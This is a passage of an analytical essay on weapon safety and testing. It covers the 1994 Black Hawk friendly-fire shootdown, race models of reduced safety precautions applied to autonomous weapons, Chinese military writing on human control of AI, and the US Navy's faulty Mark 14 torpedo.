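Snook developed the idea from an accident over northern Iraq. In 1991 a US-led coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect Kurdish refugees. American fighters patrolled the zone, Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials to Kurdish villages, and controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane directed the traffic. On 14 April 1994 two F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks, killing all 26 people aboard.

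The coalition's written rules should have prevented this. Fighters had to search the zone before any other aircraft entered. Pilots who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report it to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who could order them to stop. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation, officials designed the order to slow engagements so that commanders had time to check.

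Units rotated in and out for three years and made local adjustments to these rules. The U.S. Army's *Practical drift and logistics policy*, which retells Snook's account, describes dozens of such adjustments. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, and GAO identify several:

- The helicopters flew to the town of Zakhu so often that they received an official exception from the rule that fighters go first. Nobody told the fighter pilots.
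- The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters "as required", without times.
- Helicopter crews routinely kept the identification code for flights outside the zone after they had entered it. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that nobody had ever corrected them.
- The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency, which the operation's commander understood to be a safety measure because they lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios. The order told F-15 pilots to use ordinary radio settings with several types of aircraft, but it left Black Hawks off the list.

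Each arrangement made some sense to the people who used it, but together they left the fighter pilots believing that there were no friendly helicopters in the zone and unable to ask the helicopter crews who they were.

The events of the day then ran as follows.

1. The Black Hawks entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at Zakhu. They later took off for Irbil, deeper inside, and reported that too.
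2. The two F-15s entered about an hour after the helicopters had first done so. The helicopters were flying into mountains, and their returns faded from the AWACS screens.
3. Two minutes later the lead pilot's radar found a low, slow aircraft. He sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no answer. When he reported the contact, a controller replied that he had nothing there.
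4. The pilot tried a second, encrypted mode. It showed a friendly reply for about a second and then none. He reported again, and this time the controller saw returns at that spot but did not mention that they might be friendly.
5. The pilots flew past to look. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, and the lead pilot took them for Iraqi Hind helicopters carrying weapons.
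6. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", by which he later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters.
7. The lead pilot told the AWACS that they were engaging, and each F-15 fired one missile.

The official investigation blamed the helicopters' code for the missing reply in the first mode. GAO disagreed because, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have displayed a reply regardless of the code. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies at the same time. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could explain why the encrypted mode failed.

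Perrow's theory only partly fits this case, because the system was complex but not tightly coupled. The helicopters threatened nobody, and the operation's mission director said the fighters had time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel and return before the helicopters could leave the zone. The pilots created the hurry themselves. The task force commander thought they rushed partly because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later, and the F-15 and F-16 communities competed over who shot down enemy aircraft.

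Practical drift explains the helicopters' side better than the fighters', where the written rule was still fresh and the people under it had a motive to rush past it. A week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored a command officer's order to break off an intercept. The director of operations then reminded the F-15 unit's representative that the command officer's word was final. The two pilots in the shootdown had also read the order that required them to report. Officials of the operation told GAO that the failure came from poor discipline, and they had held a safety meeting about discipline weeks before the shootdown.

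The command officer on duty had the authority to stop the attack and a chance to hear that it was about to happen. He testified that he was considering whether the contact was an Iraqi trap, and that he had no idea the pilots would act so fast. The investigators concluded that the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. Each side could therefore take the other's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as Sagan would expect in a system with backups. GAO added that a direct call to the officer might not have changed the outcome.

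Several safeguards failed together, which is much more likely than it looks on paper. If a system has five checks that each miss one error in ten, and they fail independently, an error gets past all five once in 100,000 times. But if a shared mistake, such as a false belief about who is in the area, defeats all five in one case out of 100, an error gets through about once in 100 times, roughly a thousand times as often. Adding a sixth check would hardly help if the same mistake defeated it too.

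Aircraft in the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. But units had been changing the system all along, so the early hours were weak evidence of its safety in April 1994, just as tests of old software are weak evidence that an update is safe.

Starting the day after the accident, commanders put helicopter flight times on the schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had crews paint white stripes on the rotor blades. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, the helicopter pilots had asked for a way to talk to the fighters six months before the shootdown, after fighters had repeatedly locked their radars onto them. The armed forces could fix the problem quickly, but they treated it as urgent only after 26 people had died.

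Individuals faced milder consequences than the argument from accountability would suggest. The Air Force investigated 14 officers. It court-martialled one, an AWACS officer, who was acquitted. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. In August 1995, days after a hearing in Congress, the Air Force's chief of staff found that several officers' performance evaluations had not reflected their failures, and he barred both pilots from flying duties for three years. The Air Force secretary had requested his review before the hearing, so Congress may not have been solely responsible for these steps.

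The investigation gives some support to Sagan's claim that organisations hide errors, but does not prove it. The investigators' report left out the pilots' duty to contact the command officer, and cited a former commander's mistaken statement that the officer had no authority to decide. GAO found no evidence that anyone had improperly influenced the investigators. But it could not rule out improper influence over the later disciplinary decisions, because the Department of Defense refused to let it interview the officials who made them.

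### The reply from aircraft carriers

Other researchers think these theorists have studied too many disasters and too few successes. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck next to fuel and bombs. Many sailors are young and soon leave for other posts. By Perrow's standards a carrier is complex and tightly coupled, yet serious accidents were rare.

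The researchers attribute this to habits that an organisation can learn. Crews train constantly, several people watch each important step, and authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can halt flight operations. Staff turnover also has a different effect on a carrier than it had over Iraq. Newcomers arrive so often that crews must keep teaching the procedures, which gives them regular chances to notice when practice has slipped.

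The carrier is an encouraging example, but units with autonomous weapons lack some of its crews' advantages. Deck crews repeat the same operation many times a day, see their mistakes at once, and may die from them. A unit with a loitering munition may use it rarely and never find out what it hit. Like the carrier, the operation over Iraq had highly trained people, several layers of checking and an officer with the power to intervene. But it lacked the carrier crews' shared practice, because the helicopter and fighter units received different instructions and seldom worked together.

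A military that wanted to apply the safety habits of aircraft carrier crews to its autonomous weapons would need to practise with the weapons often, record what the weapons attacked, and protect people who report errors. This takes money and time, and the people who buy weapons are usually short of both.

### What buyers, suppliers and testers gain

A programme manager, the official who runs the purchase of a weapon, usually answers for its schedule and budget. Suppose that more tests would delay a weapon by six months, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it has a serious fault. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault comes to light before the manager moves to another job. If he skips the tests, the army faces a 20 per cent risk of fielding a faulty weapon, but he faces only a 2 per cent risk of still being in post when the fault is found. The delay would almost certainly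 appear on his record, so even a manager who isn't reckless might decide that the weapon has had enough tests.

Suppliers earn money when the government accepts a weapon, so they too gain from early delivery. A company that hopes for further orders has some reason to worry about its reputation, though less if records of failures are secret or if the army has nobody else to buy from. The supplier also tends to know more than anyone about the software's weaknesses. Unless the contract requires it to hand over its test data, the army may have to pay to rediscover them.

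Testers have the opposite bias. They build a reputation by finding faults, and nobody blames them for the soldiers who died because a useful weapon arrived a year late. This makes them a good check on the programme manager, but only if he doesn't control their budget or promotion. It also makes some of their objections wrong. A defensive weapon that wrongly attacks once in 1,000 encounters might still save more lives than it takes if the troops would otherwise have no defence.

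War changes this balance by making the harm done by delay more obvious. A rival building similar weapons has the same effect, which formal models of competition try to work out. Either one makes the manager's case for skipping tests stronger and more respectable, though the weapon is still just as likely to have a fault.

### Who should be able to stop a weapon

These accounts disagree about where the power to stop a weapon should lie.

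| Account | Who should hold the power | How the power could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Military self-interest | The commander who will use the weapon and answer for it | The victims are people whose deaths cost the commander little |
| Perrow's normal accidents | Officials who can refuse to field the weapon at all | They approve it and rely on extra safeguards |
| Sagan on hidden errors | An outsider with access to incident records | Units don't report their near misses |
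| Vaughan's normalisation of deviance | A reviewer who took no part in earlier approvals and applies the original limit | The limit was never a number |
| Snook's practical drift | Someone who watches what different units do and can suspend operations | Inspectors check only the written procedures |
| High-reliability research | Anyone close to the weapon who sees a danger | Stopping it harms the person's career |
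| Procurement incentives | A tester independent of the programme manager | The manager or his superiors control the tester's budget |

The directive comes closest to Perrow's answer, because its senior review lets high officials refuse a weapon before anyone fields it. But those officials belong to the department that wants the weapon, so Sagan would probably want Congress or another outsider to see the incidents as well. The directive also requires monitoring of how units use an approved weapon, which could in principle catch practical drift if the monitors visit the units and can suspend its use.

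Adding people who can stop a weapon doesn't necessarily make it safer. This approach seems to work on a carrier deck, because everyone can see the danger and knows they are expected to act. Over Iraq, the command officer had the authority but misjudged how much time he had to use it. The operator of a supervised autonomous weapon could make the same mistake, with less time to correct it.

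## Whether rivalry between states lowers safety

A programme manager who wants to skip tests has a stronger case if a foreign rival is building the same weapon. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Work's question to explain how a state could give up human control because it expects its rival to do the same. This reasoning assumes that rivalry makes states less careful and that the rival intends to take people out of the decision. Formal models help to check the first assumption, and Chinese military writing offers some evidence on the second.

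### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They did not model a particular weapon, but they suggest that the model also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

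Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

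The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. A leader that tried to keep its safety at 0.6 would fail, because the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from losing.

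These numbers aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1. The useful result is that even a careful leader has to cut its precautions because of what the follower might do, and it cuts them more when its lead is small or the hostility is strong.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

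| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are safest, because they don't know when the race is close. But ignorance helps less when a state overestimates its rival. Trager (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that such a state may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety, whereas one that learns it is far behind may give up.

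The first atomic bomb shows that fear of a rival can keep a project going even after the rival has been defeated. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports that physicists still worried about a catastrophe when they tested the bomb in 1945. It attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb, although Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

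### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues built a model in which two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most capable version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology without risk, unless its rival wins first.

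One would expect engineers to reduce the danger by making the most capable version safer. They do reduce the risk of each deployment, but they also make states more willing to deploy, which researchers call risk compensation. In one example, enmity is fairly low (0.3), one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The states' behaviour depends on the risk of the most capable version:

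- Above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most capable version.
- Below about 17 per cent, both states deploy the most capable version they have, whoever is ahead.

If engineers reduce the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, given the other values in the example. Even if they reduced the risk to 8 per cent, the race would be more than twice as dangerous as it was at 21 per cent. These figures are best cases, because Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the safest stable behaviour.

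Once both states use the most capable version of a weapon, they can't respond to a safety improvement by becoming more reckless, so further improvements reduce the danger. States are more likely to reach this point when enmity is high. Safety research should therefore be most clearly useful between bitter enemies or during a war, and most likely to backfire between cautious rivals who have held a weapon back because it makes too many mistakes.

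Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of killing civilians or starting a war by accident. They added that partial improvements might persuade governments to field them while large risks remained. The same could happen with a munition that barely meets a reviewer's standard. Each one would make fewer errors than the version that failed review, but the army might use thousands of them where it had used none before.

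In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead means less safety. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one in which a state is far behind, if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology still has a decent chance of winning. The laggard then takes the risk of using the technology it has, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A laggard that catches up has learned enough to get the same performance with less risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, catching up doesn't make anyone better at safety. Which model fits weapons better probably depends on whether the laggard catches up by doing its own testing or by copying a design it doesn't fully understand.

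### Who suffers when a weapon fails

Both models assume a disaster that hurts every competitor, but most weapon accidents don't hurt all sides. If a loitering munition misidentifies and strikes one of its own side's vehicles, the army that launched it suffers and its rival may benefit.

The Armstrong model can reflect this if we assume that when the leader's system fails, the follower is unharmed and gets 1, because it can then finish its own system without hurrying. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can now keep its safety at 0.8, twice the earlier figure, because the follower has more to gain from waiting. The follower would expect almost 0.6 from undercutting the leader and 0.6 from waiting (an 80 per cent chance of 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of 1). If the leader's failure left the follower no better off than an ordinary defeat would, the leader could still keep its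 safety at 0.7.

This doesn't remove the pressure altogether. Stafford and colleagues tested a version of their model in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and their main results held. States no longer had a reason to deploy early to prevent a rival's disaster, but they still took risks to avoid losing. The paper cites American military aviation in the Second World War as an example of harm that falls mostly on the country taking the risk. The forces changed aircraft rapidly, and accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

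Even without a rival, a government has less incentive to be careful when accidents harm bystanders rather than its own troops. Suppose that fielding a drone a year early is worth 10 to a government, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of accidents that do harm worth 100. If the harm falls on the government's own troops, the expected loss is 20 and it should wait. If nine-tenths of the harm falls on foreign villagers whom it ignores, it counts a loss of only 2 and fields the drone. A rival might raise the value of early fielding from 10 to 25, and then the government would go ahead even if its own troops bore all the harm. So rivalry matters most for the safety of a state's own troops, because a government that ignores harm to the villagers would put them at risk even without a rival.

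The original assumption that a disaster harms all sides fits accidental escalation much better. If an autonomous patrol boat sinks a foreign warship in peacetime, both countries may end up in a war that neither wanted. The country that owns the boat therefore has a reason to be careful, but fear of reacting too slowly also gives it a reason to let the boat fire without human approval.

Scharre compares this with financial markets, where automated trading in milliseconds has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators there can impose "circuit breakers" on every trader, which halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on an equivalent.

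Governments have knowingly accepted such risks. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded and they couldn't reach him. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war. The United States, a democracy with a strong interest in central control, loosened that control to avoid losing a war, even though a nuclear war would have harmed both sides.

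Weapons differ from the models in two other ways that should reduce the pressure. Fielding an autonomous drone first usually brings a smaller advantage than winning a race for a decisive advantage, because a rival may field a better drone the next year. Precautions also don't always reduce performance. A drone that enemy jamming sends off course is dangerous to bystanders and useless to its owner, so making it more robust can improve both safety and performance. Scharre observes that armed forces have strong reasons to want robust weapons, often stronger than those of commercial buyers. Human approval of each target is harder to defend on these grounds, because it takes time and needs a working radio link.

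### The dispute over an "arms race"

Whether states are in an arms race depends partly on the definition. Scharre uses one from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who looked for abnormal growth in two rivals' military spending. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while arms races produced more than 10 per cent and sometimes 20 to 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the growth of the total budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by whichever military learns to use the technology.

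CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that the leading AI companies mostly seek profit and don't build weapons. It is also hard to tell who is ahead, because analysts can support almost any conclusion by choosing whether to measure deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing or business adoption. But the models' results about leads and close races assume that each state can tell how far ahead or behind it is.

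Others think the competition is a race. Stafford and colleagues describe the great powers as locked in an increasingly dangerous race for military uses of AI. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the editors treat the race between the United States and China as real and expect it to intensify, but they mean the race for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Defense Secretary Hegseth, quoted in Lawfare, has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins".

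Scharre is convincing about the spending, but his definition leaves out much of the danger. Software is cheap compared with battleships, so states could compete recklessly over it without visibly affecting their budgets. He accepts this. He thinks belief in a race could lead armies to field badly tested systems, and he advises governments not to claim that there is an "AI arms race". In the models, too, the fear of losing lowers safety, and that fear doesn't depend on how much anyone spends.

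The historical evidence that rivalry causes shortcuts is weaker than the theory. Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case is good evidence that armed forces cut testing under pressure, but here the pressure came from a funding deadline, and nothing in the account suggests that a foreign competitor was about to field a similar aircraft.

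### What Chinese military writers say about control

American officials often expect China to be less careful. Scharre writes that Russia and China are undoubtedly less concerned than the United States about ethics, safety and international law. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, predicted in 2021 that both countries would probably field systems that had been tested less rigorously. If American planners believe this, they have a reason to loosen human control before China does.

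Writers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, worry about unreliable AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Many of the writers feared that untrustworthy systems could hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a war, and some thought the PLA's own standards and testing were too weak. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found similar worries about loss of control and unintended first strikes in 2023 issues of the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the commission that runs the armed forces. He also found writers who expected AI to eventually dominate battlefield decisions.

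More recent journal articles seem less reassuring. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Their writers discussed scarce data, weak algorithms, hidden backdoors and officers who don't understand AI, but paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. Most were interested in using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Concern may have faded since 2023, but the difference might also come from the choice of publications, so the three reviews can't establish a trend.

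China's official position is that people stay in charge. On the last day of 2024, a *PLA Daily* article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that the article also said people usually still make the final decision in autonomous missile defence and other advanced systems. The slogan allows less human control than that example. It arguably covers a commander who plans an attack and lets drones pick their targets within it, much as the American directive allows human judgment to come well before a weapon fires.

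Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, used keyword searches to count *PLA Daily* articles that gave the human commander final authority over AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's articles on AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share increased only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Still, the newspaper didn't drop the message as its enthusiasm for AI grew. Writers usually argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war. They rarely mention the Communist Party's control over the army in this context, though Lim warns that a professional argument can serve a political purpose.

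Outsiders can learn from the newspaper what the leadership permits officers to write, but little about how units would fight. The PLA's purchases may reveal more. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of public requests the PLA made to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance and targeting in *China's Military AI Wish List*. As Lim reports, they have argued elsewhere that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may use AI advice to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

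A desire for central control could therefore lead leaders either to reject autonomous weapons or to adopt them. Those who fear losing control of their forces have a reason to distrust weapons that act alone, but those who distrust their officers may prefer software. By January 2026, Xi Jinping had lost or removed five of the six officers appointed with him to the top military commission in 2022. Lim argues that such purges encourage the remaining officers to send false reports to their superiors, which would mislead AI systems that depend on those reports. This is less of a problem for a munition that works from its own camera than for a system that advises a general on whether his units are ready.

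This evidence gives little support to the confident claim that China plans to drop human control first, though it doesn't show that China would keep it in a war. Chinese officials can make the same accusation against the United States. In March 2026 a Chinese defence spokesman was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He responded by calling for all relevant weapons to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). A Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's remarks about speed could reasonably conclude that the United States will give up human control first.

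## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1941 to 1943

Combat can also push armed forces to fix a bad weapon. The US Navy entered the Second World War in December 1941 with a new submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, which had passed its peacetime tests. In combat it often ran underneath its target, exploded too early or hit a ship without exploding. The officers responsible for the torpedo at first blamed the crews, and the Navy took almost two years to find and fix all three faults.

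The Mark 14 was not an autonomous weapon, because the crew chose a ship and aimed at it. But after launch the torpedo had to hold its depth and set off its warhead without help, so the crew had to rely on tests others had done years earlier.

### How it kept its depth and exploded

A steam turbine drove the torpedo at up to 46 knots. Water pressure rises with depth, so the depth mechanism measured the pressure outside the hull and moved the rudders until the reading matched the depth the crew had set.

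The reading is only right if the mechanism measures the pressure of still water. Water flowing past a fast torpedo presses harder on the nose and less hard on most of the body and tail. Frederick Milford, who explains the problem in an article for the Naval Submarine League, puts the extra pressure on the nose at 45 knots at the equivalent of 88 feet of depth. This figure is roughly *v*²/2*g*, where *v* is the torpedo's speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. An instrument elsewhere on the hull is wrong by some fraction *c* of it:

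measured depth = true depth + *c* × *v*²/2*g*

The designers had moved the depth mechanism to the tail, where *c* was negative, so the mechanism measured too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. If *c* was −0.1, for example, a torpedo at 45 knots would run about 9 feet too deep. The error would be almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

The Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead in two ways. The magnetic trigger was meant for torpedoes that passed under the keel, where ships had no armour. A ship's steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and as the torpedo entered the distorted field, the change produced a voltage in a coil, which released the firing pin. If the torpedo hit the hull instead, the jolt dislodged a heavy ring that released the same pin. A spring then drove the pin vertically, at right angles to the torpedo's path, to start the explosion.

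### Why peacetime tests missed the faults

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for the torpedo, and its station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested it. Newport had held a monopoly on American torpedoes since 1923, so no other organisation had a reason to look for its mistakes.

Newport checked how deep torpedoes ran with a recorder that also measured water pressure. The recorder happened to sit at a point on the test head where the pressure was too low by almost the same amount as at the tail, so the two instruments gave matching readings that were both wrong. Testing the recorder in a tank wouldn't have revealed the error, which appeared only when the torpedo was moving. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history of the war, Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets to see how deep they really ran. But nets were costly and hung crookedly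 in a current, so when the net results differed from the recorder's, the staff believed the recorder.

The test torpedoes were also too light. Newport fitted them with heads that made them float at the end of a run so that it could recover them, but the Bureau kept making the real warhead heavier. Newport recovered them mainly to save money, since a torpedo during the Depression cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine. To avoid damaging torpedoes or target ships, crews set practice shots to run under the target, and nobody measured how far under they went. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes had malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their heads from a seabed 90 feet down, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

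The magnetic exploder had only one live trial before the war, against an old submarine in May 1926. The Bureau's history says the first shot sank it, while WW2DB, an online database of the war, says that one of two torpedoes passed underneath without exploding. Most other tests of the exploder took place at about the same magnetic latitude. The Earth's magnetic field slopes at about 60 degrees to the horizontal near Newport, which suits this kind of exploder, but the field is nearly horizontal close to the magnetic equator, and the exploder works less well there.

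In 1939 Newport reported premature explosions that it could not explain. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers weren't testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. It also kept the exploder secret from the fleet until the summer of 1941, giving crews a version without the magnetic part. Britain, Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders, so the secrecy mostly kept the device from people who could have found its faults.

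Untested precautions could also do harm. *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), a Navy history of wartime torpedoes, describes rules that made pilots fly low and slowly when dropping the related Mark 13, to keep it from breaking. This exposed the pilots to enemy fighters. Tests after the Battle of Midway in 1942 showed that it also made the torpedo hit the water at a flat angle, which damaged it more and made it less reliable.

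The Japanese navy fired live torpedoes at real ships before the war, and its torpedoes were reliable. It expected to fight a larger American fleet, so in this case fear of a stronger rival led to more testing. But Japan spent more than a decade on its best torpedo, and a country that expects war within months doesn't have that much time.

### The net tests of 1942

On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four ships and missed with all of them, although the last four shots had a textbook set-up. Other captains soon had similar patrols. The Bureau of Ordnance suspected operator error, but tests at the Newport torpedo station in October 1941 had already suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep. Newport had not told the submarine commands. It tested the torpedo again in February and March 1942 and got the same result, and the Bureau informed the whole submarine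 force on 29 April.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the southwest Pacific, decided to measure the depth himself. He had no permission from the Bureau. In June 1942 his men hung a fishing net in the bay at Albany, Western Australia, and the submarine *Skipjack* fired at it from 850 yards. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* gives the results of three shots with torpedoes weighted like live ones:

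| Depth set | Depth at the net | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | 25 feet | 15 feet |
| 10 feet | 18 feet | 8 feet |
| 0 feet | 11 feet | 11 feet |

The average depth error in the first net test was about 11 feet. The test avoided Newport's mistake because the holes in the net showed where the torpedoes went, regardless of what their instruments measured. The Bureau objected that the torpedoes had not been balanced properly. Lockwood repeated the test on 18 July with another submarine, *Saury*, and three torpedoes set to 10 feet went through the net at 21, according to WW2DB. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then ordered the Bureau to investigate, and on 1 August it confirmed an error of 10 feet.

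Once crews knew about the depth error, they could correct for it by setting the torpedo 10 feet shallower. But before the first net test, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, and the Navy had removed some captains from command for poor results.

### Turning off the magnetic exploder

Once torpedoes ran shallower, the second fault became easier to see. They now entered a ship's magnetic field further from the hull, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Submariners thought that about 10 per cent of their shots exploded early, while the Bureau analysed their combat reports and put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. In 800 shots, those rates would give about 80 early explosions or at most 16, a gap too large to be explained by a small sample. The two sides disagreed about what the captains had seen, because an early explosion can look like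 a hit through a periscope.

Some captains turned off the magnetic part of the exploder against orders and then, Cox writes, exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. They may have sunk more ships by disobeying, but they gave the Bureau false data about how the exploder performed.

Lockwood, by now in command at Pearl Harbor, had better evidence from American codebreakers, who were reading Japanese radio messages, some of which reported torpedoes that had exploded early. He took this to Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, who on 24 June 1943 ordered his submarines and destroyers to turn off the magnetic part. (The Bureau's history dates the order to 24 July, probably by mistake.) The next day, the Bureau asked why. It had proposed other remedies, including making the torpedo travel 700 yards instead of 450 before it could explode,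 but according to a second article from the Naval Submarine League, Nimitz thought it impracticable to choose the right conditions for each shot.

Nimitz's order did not cover the submarines in the southwest Pacific. Their new commander, Ralph Christie, had helped develop the exploder at Newport and feared that the Navy would give up on it altogether. His crews had to keep using it for at least another five months.

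### *Tinosa* and the drop tests

With the magnetic part off, a torpedo had to hit a ship to explode. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* found *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a Japanese tanker of more than 19,000 tons. Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit's first shots caused two explosions and stopped the ship. He then moved into position for a square hit and fired one torpedo after another, watching each through the periscope. The eleventh hit the tanker, turned right and jumped out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote in his report, which the Submarine Force Museum quotes.

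Daspit fired 15 torpedoes in all. *Allied Warships* lists ten hits and eight duds, while the Bureau's history lists 12 claimed hits, which would mean ten duds. He kept his last torpedo for inspection, and staff at the base found nothing wrong with it.

Until then the statistics had supported the Bureau. A mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, with over 600 hits. If the exploder had really failed only nine times in about 600 hits, eight duds in a row would have been practically impossible unless *Tinosa* had a bad batch. The captains must have recorded many duds as misses.

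Lockwood's staff fired two or three torpedoes, depending on the account, at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. One failed, and when they took it apart they found that the firing pin had moved but had not struck hard enough. They then dropped ten dummy warheads with real exploders 90 feet onto a steel plate. An object dropped from that height lands at about 45 knots, so the drops were an inexpensive way to simulate a square hit at high speed. Seven of the ten exploders failed.

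Ten drops were enough to show that the exploder was bad, though not to measure the dud rate precisely, since seven failures are compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. Proving that a weapon rarely fails can take thousands of trials. The tests also showed why the best shots failed most often. A torpedo that hit at 90 degrees stopped so abruptly that the pin jammed against its guides. A glancing hit put less force on the pin, and the museum attributes *Tinosa*'s two explosions to such hits. The exploder had worked at 33.5 knots, but at 46.3 knots the forces were almost twice as large.

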